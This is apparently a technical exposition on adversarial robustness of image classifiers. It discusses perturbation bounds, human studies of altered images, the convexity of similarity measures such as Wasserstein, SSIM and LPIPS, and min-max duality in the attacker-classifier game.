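Confusing one scale with another causes a much larger error. Many programs divide pixel values by their standard deviation before passing them to the network. If that deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 becomes about 0.125. An attack that uses ε = 0.031 on the new scale can then change each original pixel value by only about 2/255 instead of 8/255. A defence tested against it would look much stronger than it is.

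### When two classes are too close together

An ε can be too large for a reason that requires no human judgement. Let a be an image of a cat and b an image of a dog, and suppose that ‖a − b‖ ≤ 2ε in some norm. Their average, m = (a + b)/2, satisfies

‖m − a‖ = ‖m − b‖ = ‖a − b‖/2 ≤ ε,

so an attacker can reach m from either image. The classifier has to give m a single label. If it answers "cat", the attack on the dog succeeds, and if it answers "dog", the attack on the cat succeeds. Any other answer is wrong for both. No classifier, however good, can withstand every attack on both images.

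For example, if no pixel value differs by more than 14/255 between the two images, their average is within 7/255 of each, so either image can be changed into that average at ε = 8/255. If a test collection of 10,000 images contained 100 such pairs, with no image in more than one pair, robust accuracy could not exceed 99%. In the extreme case of ε = 0.5, 2ε equals the full pixel range, so every pair of images is too close, and any image can be changed into the same uniform grey.

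Conversely, suppose that images with different labels are always more than 2ε apart. Consider a classifier that gives every input the label of the nearest image in the collection. If x' is within ε of x, and b is an image with a different label, then

d(x', b) ≥ d(x, b) − d(x', x) > 2ε − ε = ε.

The original x is within ε of x', and every image with a wrong label is further away, so the image nearest to x' has the correct label. This classifier withstands every such attack on the images in the collection.

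*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured these separations in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet, both between training images of different classes and between test images and training images of other classes. At the ε the paper treats as typical for each dataset, both separations were three to seven times ε, and so greater than 2ε, except for a handful of very noisy images. At ε = 8/255, these ratios would give separations between 24/255 and 56/255, compared with 16/255 for 2ε.

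Overlap between classes therefore does not explain why the best network still fails on a quarter of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. There is a classifier that withstands every attack on the stored images, but it may do badly on new ones. An unaltered photograph of a cat can be closer to a stored image of a dog than to any stored image of a cat, because the separation only guarantees that the dog image is more than 2ε away.

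The measurement covers only collected images. An attacker can alter an 8 into a convincing 3 that is not in MNIST, and this 3 may be much closer to the 8 than any 3 in the dataset. Human observers have to judge whether such images exist within ε.

### Changes within the bound that alter the meaning

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter argued in 2018 that closeness in an Lp norm is neither sufficient nor necessary for two images to look alike. If they are right, an Lp bound admits some images that no longer look like the original and excludes some that still do.

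The clearest evidence that the bound allows images that no longer show the same thing comes from MNIST. An ordinary attack changes the classifier's answer but not the true label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) tried the reverse, altering digits so that people would see a different digit while the classifier's answer stayed the same. An automatic method produced 100 examples for both L0 and L∞, with L∞ budgets of 0.3 and 0.4, and the researchers made another 50 by hand. Each participant classified 100 digits, half unaltered and half drawn at random from the altered ones.

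Under both norms, some of the altered digits changed people's answers. On those digits, networks that were more robust to ordinary perturbations agreed with people less often. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found the same pattern in an earlier human study with 100 test digits and five networks, although its L0 results were less clear-cut. Both papers compared the networks only on digits that had changed people's answers, so the comparison doesn't show how common such digits are.

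Adversarial training can produce this result because it rewards a network for giving the same answer everywhere in the admissible set. If the set around an 8 contains an image that people read as a 3, the network learns to classify that image as an 8 too, and robust accuracy counts this mistake as a success. If 10 of 100 admissible sets contained an image with a different true label, a classifier that always agreed with people would score 90%, while one that kept the original label throughout each set could score 100%.

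Rounding each pixel would often undo such an alteration, as in the argument for 0.25. It removes a stroke with a value of 0.3 on a blank background and restores an inked line lowered to 0.7 to full strength. People, however, see the faint new stroke and the weakened old one. The picture can therefore become ambiguous to a person while a computer can still separate the classes.

Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network with L2 budgets up to 4.5 and said that perturbations of this size could confuse even a human. A budget of 4.5 is enough to change 20 pixels from white to black, which can open or close a loop.

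The evidence for CIFAR-10 is thinner. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) uses two upper limits in its tests: 16/255, up to which it describes the perturbation as barely detectable, and 30/255, beyond which it considers the class too severely altered for a person to recognise. These limits are the authors' own judgements, illustrated with a few images, and would put 8/255 well within the safe range. However, in a small human test in 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues found that people also misclassified some of the 8/255 images that had fooled their best network. CIFAR-10 images are so small that some are hard to recognise even unaltered.

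### Changes outside the bound that nobody would mind

If every value of an image rises by 10/255, the picture becomes slightly brighter and still shows the same thing, but a bound of ε = 8/255 excludes the new image. If a picture of a fine black-and-white chessboard moves sideways by one square, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The L∞ distance between the two pictures is 1, the largest possible, although most viewers would not notice the difference.

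*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested larger changes of this kind with people. Its attacks alter an image's colours or texture without limiting the pixel changes. For comparison, it ran an ordinary gradient attack twice, once with a small budget and once with a budget loosened to match the size of the colour and texture perturbations. It measured the probability that a participant preferred the altered image, where 0.5 means no preference.

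When the average L∞ distance of the gradient attack rose to about 0.35, about eleven times 8/255, its score fell from 0.497 to 0.332. The scores of the new attacks fell much less at larger distances, from 0.476 to 0.437 for colour changes and from 0.433 to 0.406 for texture changes. The paper describes neither decrease as significant. People can find one altered image acceptable and another clearly worse even when both are the same distance from the original.

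*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) examined how far an image can be changed before people notice. If a norm matched human perception, this distance would be the same for every kind of change. None of the pixel norms met this condition in the paper's behavioural experiment, and neither did several more elaborate measures of similarity. The norm with p = 3 came closest, but the distance still varied considerably.

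A person can see that a photograph has become brighter and still recognise the cat in it, so a bound that keeps changes imperceptible would have to be much tighter than one that only preserves the content. The attack problem needs only the looser bound, because it assumes only that the label stays correct. Yet many papers justify ε on the grounds that the change is imperceptible. That condition is stronger than they need, and perturbations at 0.3 on MNIST plainly don't meet it.

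### Do robust networks see what people see?

Reznik and colleagues tested whether training within a bound also makes a network's categories more human outside it. They used four ImageNet networks, all trained at 4/255. For each test image, they chose two of the networks and assigned them different labels, such as "lion" and "golden retriever". A search program then adjusted the inputs of an image generator until each network was confident in its assigned label, producing 1,008 images in total. Sixty participants chose between the two labels, and every image received ten judgements.

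On images made so that two networks would disagree, each of the four networks matched people's choices in 48.6% to 51.3% of cases. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's choice in 85.0% to 86.8% of cases. Much of this gap follows from the design. The two networks disagree on every image, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over all four networks has to be about 50%. The comparison does show that no network was clearly closer to people than the rest.

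The fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants in 67.3% of cases on average, while participants agreed with each other in 81.3%. These networks share some of the human categories, but their lower agreement weakens the case for treating high robust accuracy as a sign of human-like vision. The experiment cannot show whether 4/255 preserves the content of an image, because the generated images are not small changes to photographs.

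### A minimum requirement

Carlini and colleagues defend the bound against critics such as Gilmer and colleagues by treating it as a testable minimum requirement. A classifier should keep its answer when an image changes too little to alter what it shows. To serve this purpose, the bound does not have to cover every change that people would overlook. Mądry and colleagues themselves called for more comprehensive notions of perceptual similarity, and RobustBench described Lp bounds as a starting point because researchers had studied them most.

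This is a good answer to the complaint about brightness, colour and texture. A minimum requirement can leave out harmless changes without becoming false.

Treating robustness as a minimum requirement does not work for the altered MNIST digits. If the admissible set around an 8 contains a 3, a classifier can meet the requirement only by labeling that 3 as an 8. The requirement is sound only if every image in the set keeps its label. At 0.3 on MNIST, the human studies show that this condition fails for some digits. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it probably holds for most images but not all, so the highest robust accuracy a human-like classifier could reach is probably somewhat below 100%. The best network, at 75.28%, may still be some way below that limit, but the limit's exact value will matter more as results improve.

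Lowering ε, as *SORA* did for TissueMNIST, removes images whose meaning has changed, but it also excludes more harmless changes. To admit a uniform brightening by 10/255, an L∞ bound must also admit every other pattern of changes up to 10/255, including those an attacker designs to blur the difference between a cat and a dog. Adjusting ε changes the size of the admissible set but not its shape, so admitting the brightening while excluding the harmful patterns requires a different distance measure.

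## What other measures of similarity are used, and are they convex?

A pixel norm compares two images pixel by pixel. Researchers have tried replacing it with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much brightness must move and how far to turn one image into the other. They have also tried statistics of small patches, distances between a neural network's internal activations, and limits on how far an image may be rotated or shifted. Each alternative allows some harmless changes that an L∞ bound forbids, but only the Wasserstein distance is convex wherever it is defined.

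### Wasserstein distance: moving brightness

The Wasserstein distance treats pixel values as amounts of material. It is the least total work that turns one image into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, proposed it as a bound on image attacks. Let Πᵢⱼ be the amount that moves from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ the cost per unit. Then

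W(x', x) = minimum of Σ Πᵢⱼ·Cᵢⱼ over all plans Π ≥ 0 whose rows sum to x and whose columns sum to x'.

Such a plan exists only if the pixel values in both images have the same sum. Wong and colleagues scale each sum to 1 and use the straight-line distance between pixels as the cost.

Suppose a row of six pixels is black except for a white one at the left end. Moving the white pixel one place to the right gives a Wasserstein distance of 1 from the original, and moving it to the far end gives a distance of 5. The L∞ distance is 1 in both cases, the largest possible, so any useful L∞ bound excludes both. In contrast, a uniform brightening by 10/255 changes the total brightness, so its Wasserstein distance from the original is undefined.

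At a radius of 0.1, which allows moving 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel, the attack by Wong and colleagues cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 76%. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) later showed that this attack was weak. After each gradient step, an attack has to return to the nearest admissible image, but the approximation used by Wong and colleagues returned to points well inside the admissible set. An exact method cut accuracy to 3.4% at a radius of only 0.005, where the older attack left it at 65.6% even after tuning.

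These radii are too small to allow the changes that motivated the distance. Shifting an object on a black background by one pixel gives a distance of 1, ten times the larger radius, because the centre of mass has to move one pixel. A radius of 0.005 allows all the mass in about 15 of the 3,072 values to move by one pixel, if those values are average. Wu and colleagues found that their strongest perturbations moved only a few pixels. They attribute the more natural-looking perturbations in the earlier paper to its approximation.

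The distance is convex. Let A be the cheapest plan from x to an image a, and B the cheapest plan from x to an image b. The mixture tA + (1 − t)B has no negative entries, its rows sum to x, and its columns sum to ta + (1 − t)b. It is therefore a valid plan for reaching the average image, at a cost of t·W(a, x) + (1 − t)·W(b, x). The cheapest plan can't cost more, so

W(ta + (1 − t)b, x) ≤ t·W(a, x) + (1 − t)·W(b, x).

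The argument works for any cost matrix. Some versions of the distance use squared pixel distances as costs and take the square root of the result. These versions can be non-convex, like the square-root distance for a single pixel, but their admissible sets are still convex.

Equal mass and the pixel range are both convex conditions, so the set remains convex. Attack programs have to handle the two conditions together, because clipping a value of 1.2 to 1 removes 0.2 from the total mass and leaves the distance undefined. Wu and colleagues wrote a separate repair step for this reason. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, the repair raised the network's accuracy from 42.6% to 63.4%.

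A convex set can still be hard to handle. Many methods for proving robustness start from an interval of possible values for each pixel. Wong and colleagues point out that even a small Wasserstein budget can empty or fill any single pixel, so each interval covers the full range and these methods cannot prove robustness.

The argument for the Wasserstein distance is geometric. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) found that it grows roughly in proportion to the strength of common image changes, while L2 distance does not. This is a sensible property, but neither Wong and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report testing the distance with human observers.

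### SSIM: comparing patches

The structural similarity index (SSIM) dates from 2004 and compares two images in small windows. Let μ and μ' be the mean values of a patch in the original and altered image, σ and σ' the standard deviations, and s the covariance. The score for the window is

(2μμ' + C₁)/(μ² + μ'² + C₁) × (2s + C₂)/(σ² + σ'² + C₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. The left factor compares brightness, and the right one compares contrast and pattern. Identical patches score 1. The image's score is the average over all windows, and 1 − SSIM serves as the distance.

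Brightening every pixel by 10/255 violates an L∞ bound of 8/255 but leaves the right factor of SSIM at 1. Where the original mean is 0.5, the left factor is 0.997, so even a strict SSIM bound allows the change.

Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012), in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*, studied the two factors separately. One minus either factor has the form

‖v − u‖² / (‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + c),

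a squared error divided by the strength of the two patches. Here u and v are the means, or the patches with their means subtracted. This quantity fails the triangle inequality, but its square root is a metric.

They proved that it is quasiconvex in v on the half-space where the inner product of u and v is at least −c/2, which excludes patches that clearly resemble a negative of the original. For a bound h below 1, the condition ‖v − u‖² ≤ h(‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + c) describes a ball, which is convex. For h above 1, it describes everything outside a ball, which isn't convex.

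Full convexity holds only near the original. In one dimension, with u = 1 and c = 0, the function (v − 1)²/(v² + 1) is convex from v = 0 to v = √3 (about 1.73) and concave for larger v. In higher dimensions, Brunet and colleagues found that the region of convexity is teardrop-shaped and contains a ball around u of radius about 0.73‖u‖.

These results do not carry over to the SSIM of a whole image, which is the average over its windows. A sum of quasiconvex functions need not be quasiconvex, and Brunet and colleagues could extend quasiconvexity only to a combination that bounds both components at once. For example, suppose an image has two flat grey windows. Change a adds a faint pattern with standard deviation 0.1 to the left window, and change b adds it to the right, leaving the mean unchanged. The altered window scores 0.08 and the other scores 1, so each image has an SSIM of 0.54. Averaging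 the two images leaves the pattern in both windows with standard deviation 0.05, so each window scores 0.26, as does the whole image. A bound of SSIM ≥ 0.5 admits a and b but not their average, so the admissible set is not convex.

Bounding each factor separately in each window would make the admissible set convex, because it would be an intersection of convex sets. *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021) bounds the two factors separately and obtains a convex attack problem. One of its altered images has an SSIM of 0.95 with the original.

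Hameed and György (2021) bounded SSIM itself in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*. Their attacks fooled adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers about as often as the L1-based attack of Chen and colleagues, or more often, and Hameed and György report consistently better image quality.

SSIM matches human judgement better than L2 on some images but not on others. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, compared 17 measures with human ratings of distorted images using rank correlation, which is 1 when a measure orders the images exactly as people do. One of the measures was PSNR, which ranks images of equal size exactly as L2 does. Averaged over four collections, SSIM scored 0.749 and PSNR scored 0.760. On a fifth collection, of restored and computer-generated images, SSIM scored 0.363 and PSNR scored 0.255.

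### Distances between network features

A neural network turns an image x into lists of internal values, or features, φ(x). A feature distance compares those lists instead of the pixels:

d(x', x) = ‖φ(x') − φ(x)‖.

The best-known example is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). It takes the features of two images from several layers of an image classifier, normalises them and measures the L2 distance between them. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, found that features from networks trained to classify images track human similarity judgements, even without further adjustment.

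One number is enough to show why such distances are generally not convex. Let t be the difference between two neighbouring pixels, and let the feature be |t|, which responds to an edge regardless of which side is brighter. A network can compute it with two ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, since |t| = max(t, 0) + max(−t, 0). The distance is

d(t', t) = ||t'| − |t||.

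Around t = 1 with ε = 0.1, the admissible set is [−1.1, −0.9] together with [0.9, 1.1]. (If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the intervals shrink to [−1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1].) The set is not convex, because it contains 1 and −1 but not their average, 0, where the edge has disappeared and the distance is 1. This distance is only a pseudometric, because 1 and −1 are distinct points at distance zero. Adding 0.01·|t' − t| makes it a metric, but the admissible set is still not convex, since −1 is then at distance 0.02 and 0 is at distance 1.01.

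A distance based on a single continuous feature is convex around every original only if the feature is linear. The feature can't rise and then fall, because the points sharing its value at some original would then form separate pieces, which a convex distance doesn't allow. If the feature rises, it must be convex for the distance to be convex around an original at the left end of the range, and concave for an original at the right end, so it must be linear.

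In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used LPIPS as the distance in the attack problem. They describe the set of images within the LPIPS bound as non-convex, so they project back onto it only approximately after each step. The bound allows recolourings and small local shifts that would need a very large L∞ or L2 budget.

In a study that checked LPIPS distance against human perception, people saw an original and an altered photograph for one second each and said whether the two were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. LPIPS with AlexNet features had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. The correlation is between averages for each attack and strength, so it is weaker evidence about individual images. However, the study used adversarial images,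 which most tests of image similarity leave out.

Training against LPIPS attacks also protected networks against other attacks. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a network trained this way withstood all five attacks tested (L∞, L2, JPEG-based, spatial and colour) on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% after training against L2 attacks and 0.5% after training against L∞ attacks. LPIPS training did worse on the usual test, CIFAR-10 at L∞ = 8/255, where the LPIPS-trained network that did best against the combined attacks had 28.7% accuracy, compared with 49.0% for ordinary L∞ training. No tested network had more than 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the strongest LPIPS attack.

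Newer distances agree better with ratings of ordinary distortions. The Jacobian Lens Distance (JLD) of Saini and colleagues, published in October 2026, takes features from an early layer of an image network, keeps the 64 of 384 directions that most affect the network's final output, and adds a smaller term for the change in that output. Its average correlation over the four collections is 0.926, compared with 0.802 for LPIPS with VGG features, 0.871 for DreamSim and 0.900 for DISTS, although all three used human judgements in training and JLD's features did not. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) derives a distance from a denoising network, also without human labels, and proves that it is a metric. For normally distributed data, which photographs are not, this distance reduces to the Mahalanobis distance, which is convex because it is an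 L2 distance after a linear transformation.

A distance can have a high correlation on ordinary distortions and still be unsafe as a limit on attackers. JLD divides the image into patches of 588 values and keeps 64 numbers for each, so Saini and colleagues calculate that at least 89% of the directions in which pixels can change have no first-order effect on JLD's main term. This hardly matters for JPEG artefacts or blur, but an attacker can search those directions for visible changes. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that adversarial perturbations can also mislead LPIPS and DreamSim.

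### Rotations and shifts

A spatial bound lets the attacker rotate an image by up to a certain number of degrees and shift it by a few pixels along each axis, but not recolour it. The corresponding distance could be the size of the smallest such movement that maps x to x', or infinity if none does.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that leading image classifiers are vulnerable to rotations and shifts, and that adding randomly transformed images to the training data helps relatively little. Gradient methods did not reliably find the worst rotation and shift, although they do reliably find the worst case under Lp bounds. An attacker chooses only an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift, so they can try many combinations. For example, 61 angles and seven shifts along each axis give 2,989 images.

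L∞ training gives little protection against spatial changes. Laidlaw and colleagues tested an attack that shifts pixels locally instead of moving the whole image. It reduced the accuracy of an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network from 86.8% to 4.8%.

The admissible set of rotated and shifted images is not convex. For example, shifting the five-pixel row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) by one place gives (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The average of these two is (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which has two half-bright dots and cannot be produced by shifting the original. Similarly, averaging two rotated photographs gives a double exposure. The permitted angles and shifts form a convex set, a three-dimensional box, but the map from this box to images is not linear.

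### Convexity and perception

The double exposure shows why no convex distance can match human perception exactly. The fine chessboard that moves sideways by one square still looks the same to most viewers, but the average of the two boards is uniform grey, which no longer shows a chessboard. If d is convex and d(x, x) = 0, then for the shifted board a,

d((x + a)/2, x) ≤ d(a, x)/2.

The grey image is at most half as far from the original as the shifted board is. Any convex bound that allows the shifted board must therefore also allow the grey image. This includes bounds on the Wasserstein distance.

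The measured loss from requiring convexity is smaller than this example suggests. Saini and colleagues also applied their method to the network's first features, which are linear in the pixels. The resulting distance is the length of a linear transformation of x' − x, so it is convex. Its rank correlation on TID2013, one of the four collections, is 0.803, compared with 0.850 when the features come from after the first non-linear block. On the same collection scaled to 256 pixels, LPIPS with VGG features reaches 0.757 and DISTS reaches 0.815.

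This convex distance would still limit attackers poorly. It keeps at most 64 numbers for every 588 pixel values, so changes in the directions it discards have distance zero, whatever their size. Adding a small multiple of the L2 distance would penalise those changes, and the sum would remain convex.

A convex distance can also adapt to the original image. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the features at x, and define d(x', x) = ‖J(x)(x' − x)‖. J(x) is constant for a given x, so the distance is convex in x' and its admissible sets are ellipsoids. It can still permit stronger noise in a textured area than in a clear sky. It isn't symmetric, but the attack problem only uses distances from the original. *Derivatives and Inverse of Cascaded Linear+Nonlinear Neural Models* (2017) derives such ellipsoids as an approximation and notes that the exact region may not even be convex. In two of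 the cases that Saini and colleagues plotted, the predicted ellipse matched JLD's innermost contour to within 9.2% and 10.8%. The approximation can miss distant parts of the set. For the feature |t| at t = 1, it gives [0.9, 1.1] and misses the interval around −1.

A network can be made convex by keeping the weights between its hidden layers non-negative and using activation functions that are convex and never decrease, such as ReLU (*Optimizing Functionals on the Space of Probabilities with Input Convex Neural Networks*, 2021). If h is such a network and v = x' − x, then h(v) + h(−v) − 2h(0) is convex, never negative, and zero for an unchanged image. None of the learned distances above uses this construction.

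*LipSim* (2023) provides a provable bound by training a feature distance that a perturbation δ can change by at most ‖δ‖₂. Therefore d(x + δ, x) ≤ ‖δ‖₂, and every image within L2 distance ε of the original is admissible. However, a large visible change may still have a small distance. The bound also does not imply convexity, because the edge example satisfies the same kind of bound, ||t'| − |t|| ≤ |t' − t|.

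Allowing non-convex sets improves agreement with human judgments of similarity. It is also necessary for a bound to include shifted images but exclude the double exposures made by blending them. For small changes, however, a convex distance based on good features may work nearly as well.

The average correlations in the table are those that Saini and colleagues report over the four collections of ordinary distortions.

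| Measure | Convex? | Agreement with human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (as PSNR) | yes | average correlation 0.760 |
| Wasserstein distance | yes, for images of equal total brightness; the square-root version has convex sets only | no human test by Wong and colleagues or Wu and colleagues |
| SSIM | no; each factor is convex near the original and quasiconvex on a half-space | average correlation 0.749 |
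| LPIPS | no | average correlation 0.802 (VGG); 0.94 with how often people noticed attacks (AlexNet) |
| JLD | not in general; close to an ellipsoid for small changes | average correlation 0.926 |
| JLD's method on linear features | yes | correlation 0.803 on TID2013 alone |
| Rotations and shifts | no | small movements keep the content; no ratings |

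## What does it mean to switch min and max in the game between attacker and classifier?

Bose and colleagues study an attacker who has to prepare an attack without seeing the target classifier or sending it test images. The attacker knows only the hypothesis class F, a set of classifiers that includes the target. F contains a single classifier if the attacker knows the target exactly, or every DenseNet if the attacker knows only that the target is a DenseNet, a type of image network. The attacker also has data similar to the target's training data and can train practice classifiers from F.

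An attack tuned to one practice classifier may fail against another. Bose and colleagues therefore prepare for the worst case, in which the target is the classifier in F that is most robust to the attack.

### The payoff

Against a classifier f, the payoff of a generator g is the expected loss

φ(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(g(x, y, z)), y)],

where (x, y) comes from the dataset under attack and z from a fixed noise distribution. The attacker wants this number to be large and the defender wants it to be small, so the game is zero-sum. If G is the set of generators that always keep within the bound, d(g(x, y, z), x) ≤ ε, the attacker's problem is

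max over g in G of [ min over f in F of φ(f, g) ].

For each generator, the inner minimum is the lowest expected loss that any classifier in F can achieve on the altered images. The attacker chooses the generator that maximizes this loss.

Real targets usually do well on unaltered images, so Bose and colleagues add λ times the classifier's expected loss on unaltered reference data to the payoff φ, and write the new payoff as φ_λ. A larger λ more heavily penalises classifiers that resist the attack but fail on ordinary images.

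### The adversarial distribution

Draw a labelled image (x, y) from the dataset, draw some noise z, and record the pair (g(x, y, z), y). The distribution of these pairs is the adversarial distribution p_g. The payoff is simply the expected loss under it:

φ(f, g) = E[ℓ(f(x'), y)], with (x', y) drawn from p_g.

Two generators with the same adversarial distribution are therefore interchangeable. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the data consist of two equally likely one-pixel images with the same label, one with value 0.45 and the other with value 0.55. A generator that leaves both images unchanged and a generator that swaps them produce the same distribution, so every classifier does equally well against both.

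*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) defines the attacker's options without a generator. The attacker can choose any distribution that can be produced from the data by moving each point at most ε, possibly at random, and keeping its label. The attacker therefore cannot change how common each label is, a restriction that *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) also imposes.

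### Max-min never exceeds min-max

In the max-min problem, the attacker commits to a generator first and the defender picks the classifier in response. The min-max problem reverses the order:

min over f in F of [ max over g in G of φ(f, g) ].

This is the defender's problem in adversarial training, where the attacker responds to a known classifier.

Whoever moves second has more information, so max-min should be no larger than min-max. To prove it, take any classifier f₀ in F and any generator g₀ in G. Then

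min over f of φ(f, g₀) ≤ φ(f₀, g₀) ≤ max over g of φ(f₀, g).

The left side depends only on g₀ and the right side only on f₀, so every value on the left is at most every value on the right. The largest value on the left, max-min, is therefore at most the smallest value on the right, min-max. This inequality, known as weak duality, holds for any distance, loss or hypothesis class.

The advantage of moving second can be large. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, alternated on MNIST between computing an attack on the current classifier and retraining the classifier on that attack. In one series, each pixel could change by 15% of its range. The first retrained classifier misclassified 1.5% of images under the attack used to train it, but 89.2% under a new attack computed against it. Retraining on the new attack cut that error to 1.7%, but the resulting classifier misclassified 84.1%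 of images under the first attack. Each side could beat the other's last move without getting closer to a strategy that works in general.

### What equality gives each side

Suppose max-min and min-max are both equal to v, the generator g* achieves the max-min value, and the classifier f* achieves the min-max value. Then

φ(f*, g) ≤ v ≤ φ(f, g*) for every f in F and every g in G.

The right half is the attacker's guarantee that g* causes an expected loss of at least v against any classifier in F. The loss may be higher if the target is not the best defence in F. The left half is the defender's guarantee that no generator within the bound can raise the expected loss of f* above v. No other classifier in F has a worst-case expected loss below v, because g* alone causes at least that much.

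Substituting f* and g* into both halves gives φ(f*, g*) = v. The attacker cannot raise this value by changing the generator alone, and the defender cannot lower it by changing the classifier alone. The pair (f*, g*) is therefore a Nash equilibrium, also called a saddle point.

Conversely, an equilibrium implies equality. If neither side can gain by leaving the pair (f*, g*), then

min-max ≤ max over g of φ(f*, g) = φ(f*, g*) = min over f of φ(f, g*) ≤ max-min.

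Since max-min cannot exceed min-max, all of these values are equal. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) includes a proof.

Each side has a guarantee even when the max-min and min-max values differ. If they are 0.4 and 0.6, the attacker can guarantee a value of at least 0.4, and the defender can keep it to at most 0.6. Where the outcome falls between them depends on who knows the other's choice. When the values are equal, both sides could announce their strategies in advance without losing anything.

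Equality of the min-max and max-min values gives an equilibrium only if a best attack and a best classifier exist. Meunier and colleagues note that in their version of the game an optimal attack always exists, but an optimal classifier may not. If it doesn't, the defender can get as close to v as desired but can't reach it.

In *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) prove that switching min and max doesn't change the value of the game for two labels, norm-bounded perturbations and many common losses. The classifier need only be measurable. They also prove that every optimal attack is optimal against every optimal classifier. They suggest that this may explain why adversarial examples for one network often fool another, since the strongest attack depends on the data rather than on a particular network. However,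 the theorem concerns optimal classifiers, which trained networks only approximate. The paper leaves open how to compute such an attack.

### Proposition 1

Bose and colleagues' switching result, Proposition 1, says that

min over f of [ max over g of φ_λ(f, g) ] = max over g of [ min over f of φ_λ(f, g) ]

under four conditions:

- The loss is convex in the classifier's output, as cross-entropy and squared error are.
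- The distance is convex.
- The attacker may use any measurable generator that stays within the bound.
- The hypothesis class F is convex. If it contains f₁ and f₂, it also contains every classifier with the output t·f₁(x) + (1 − t)·f₂(x), for t from 0 to 1.

The first and last conditions let the defender hedge by averaging classifiers. Suppose two classifiers give the correct label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their cross-entropy losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. A classifier that averages their outputs gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Because the loss is convex, the averaged classifier's loss never exceeds the average of the two losses. The defender can choose this classifier because F is convex.

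The word "measurable" excludes functions too irregular to have an expected loss. More importantly, the third condition does not limit the generator to a particular network architecture or forbid it from using noise. The proof uses the second condition in only one step.

The set of all measurable classifiers is convex, and so is the set of linear classifiers with fixed features, where training adjusts only the weights on a predetermined list of image properties. Networks with a fixed architecture generally don't form a convex set, because computing the average of two networks' outputs may require a larger network.

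### Three points on a line

The need for noise is easy to see in an example with three data points: 0 with label +, 1 with label −, and 2 with label +. Each has probability 1/3. The distance is |x' − x|, which is convex, and ε is 0.6. The loss is cross-entropy and F contains every measurable classifier, so a classifier is any measurable function p(x) that gives the probability of + at location x. The attacker can move the three points within the intervals

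[−0.6, 0.6], [0.4, 1.6] and [1.4, 2.6].

The middle interval overlaps the left one between 0.4 and 0.6, and the right one between 1.4 and 1.6. The two outer intervals don't overlap.

A deterministic generator has to send the middle point to a single location, so it can merge that point with only one neighbour. Suppose it sends 0 and 1 to 0.5 and leaves 2 where it is. At 0.5, both labels are equally likely, so the best output is p = 1/2, with a loss of ln 2 for each of the two merged points. At 2, the classifier can output p = 1 and have no loss. The expected loss is

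(2/3)·ln 2 = 0.462.

Merging the middle point with its right neighbour gives the same value. If the generator does not merge points with different labels, the classifier can assign probability 1 to the correct label at every location, and the loss is 0. The max-min value for deterministic generators is therefore 0.462.

A randomised generator can send 0 to 0.5 and 2 to 1.5, and flip a coin to decide which of these two locations the middle point goes to. At 0.5, the label + now has probability 1/3 and the label − has probability 1/6. This location contributes

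−(1/3)·ln p − (1/6)·ln(1 − p)

to the expected loss. The contribution is smallest when 1/(3p) = 1/(6(1 − p)), which gives p = 2/3. The same calculation applies at 1.5. Added together, the two contributions are

−(2/3)·ln(2/3) − (1/3)·ln(1/3) = 0.637.

No classifier can do better against this generator, so the max-min value for randomised generators is at least 0.637.

For the min-max value, let the defender move first and choose this classifier:

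- p = 1 to the left of 0.4 and to the right of 1.6
- p = 2/3 from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 1.4 to 1.6
- p = 0 between 0.6 and 1.4

The most damaging move for either outer point is into a region with p = 2/3, where the loss is −ln(2/3) = 0.4055. The middle point can reach the same regions, where its loss is −ln(1/3) = 1.0986. The expected loss under the strongest attack is

(0.4055 + 1.0986 + 0.4055)/3 = 0.637.

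Min-max is therefore at most 0.637, while max-min with randomised generators is at least 0.637. Since max-min cannot exceed min-max, both are exactly 0.637.

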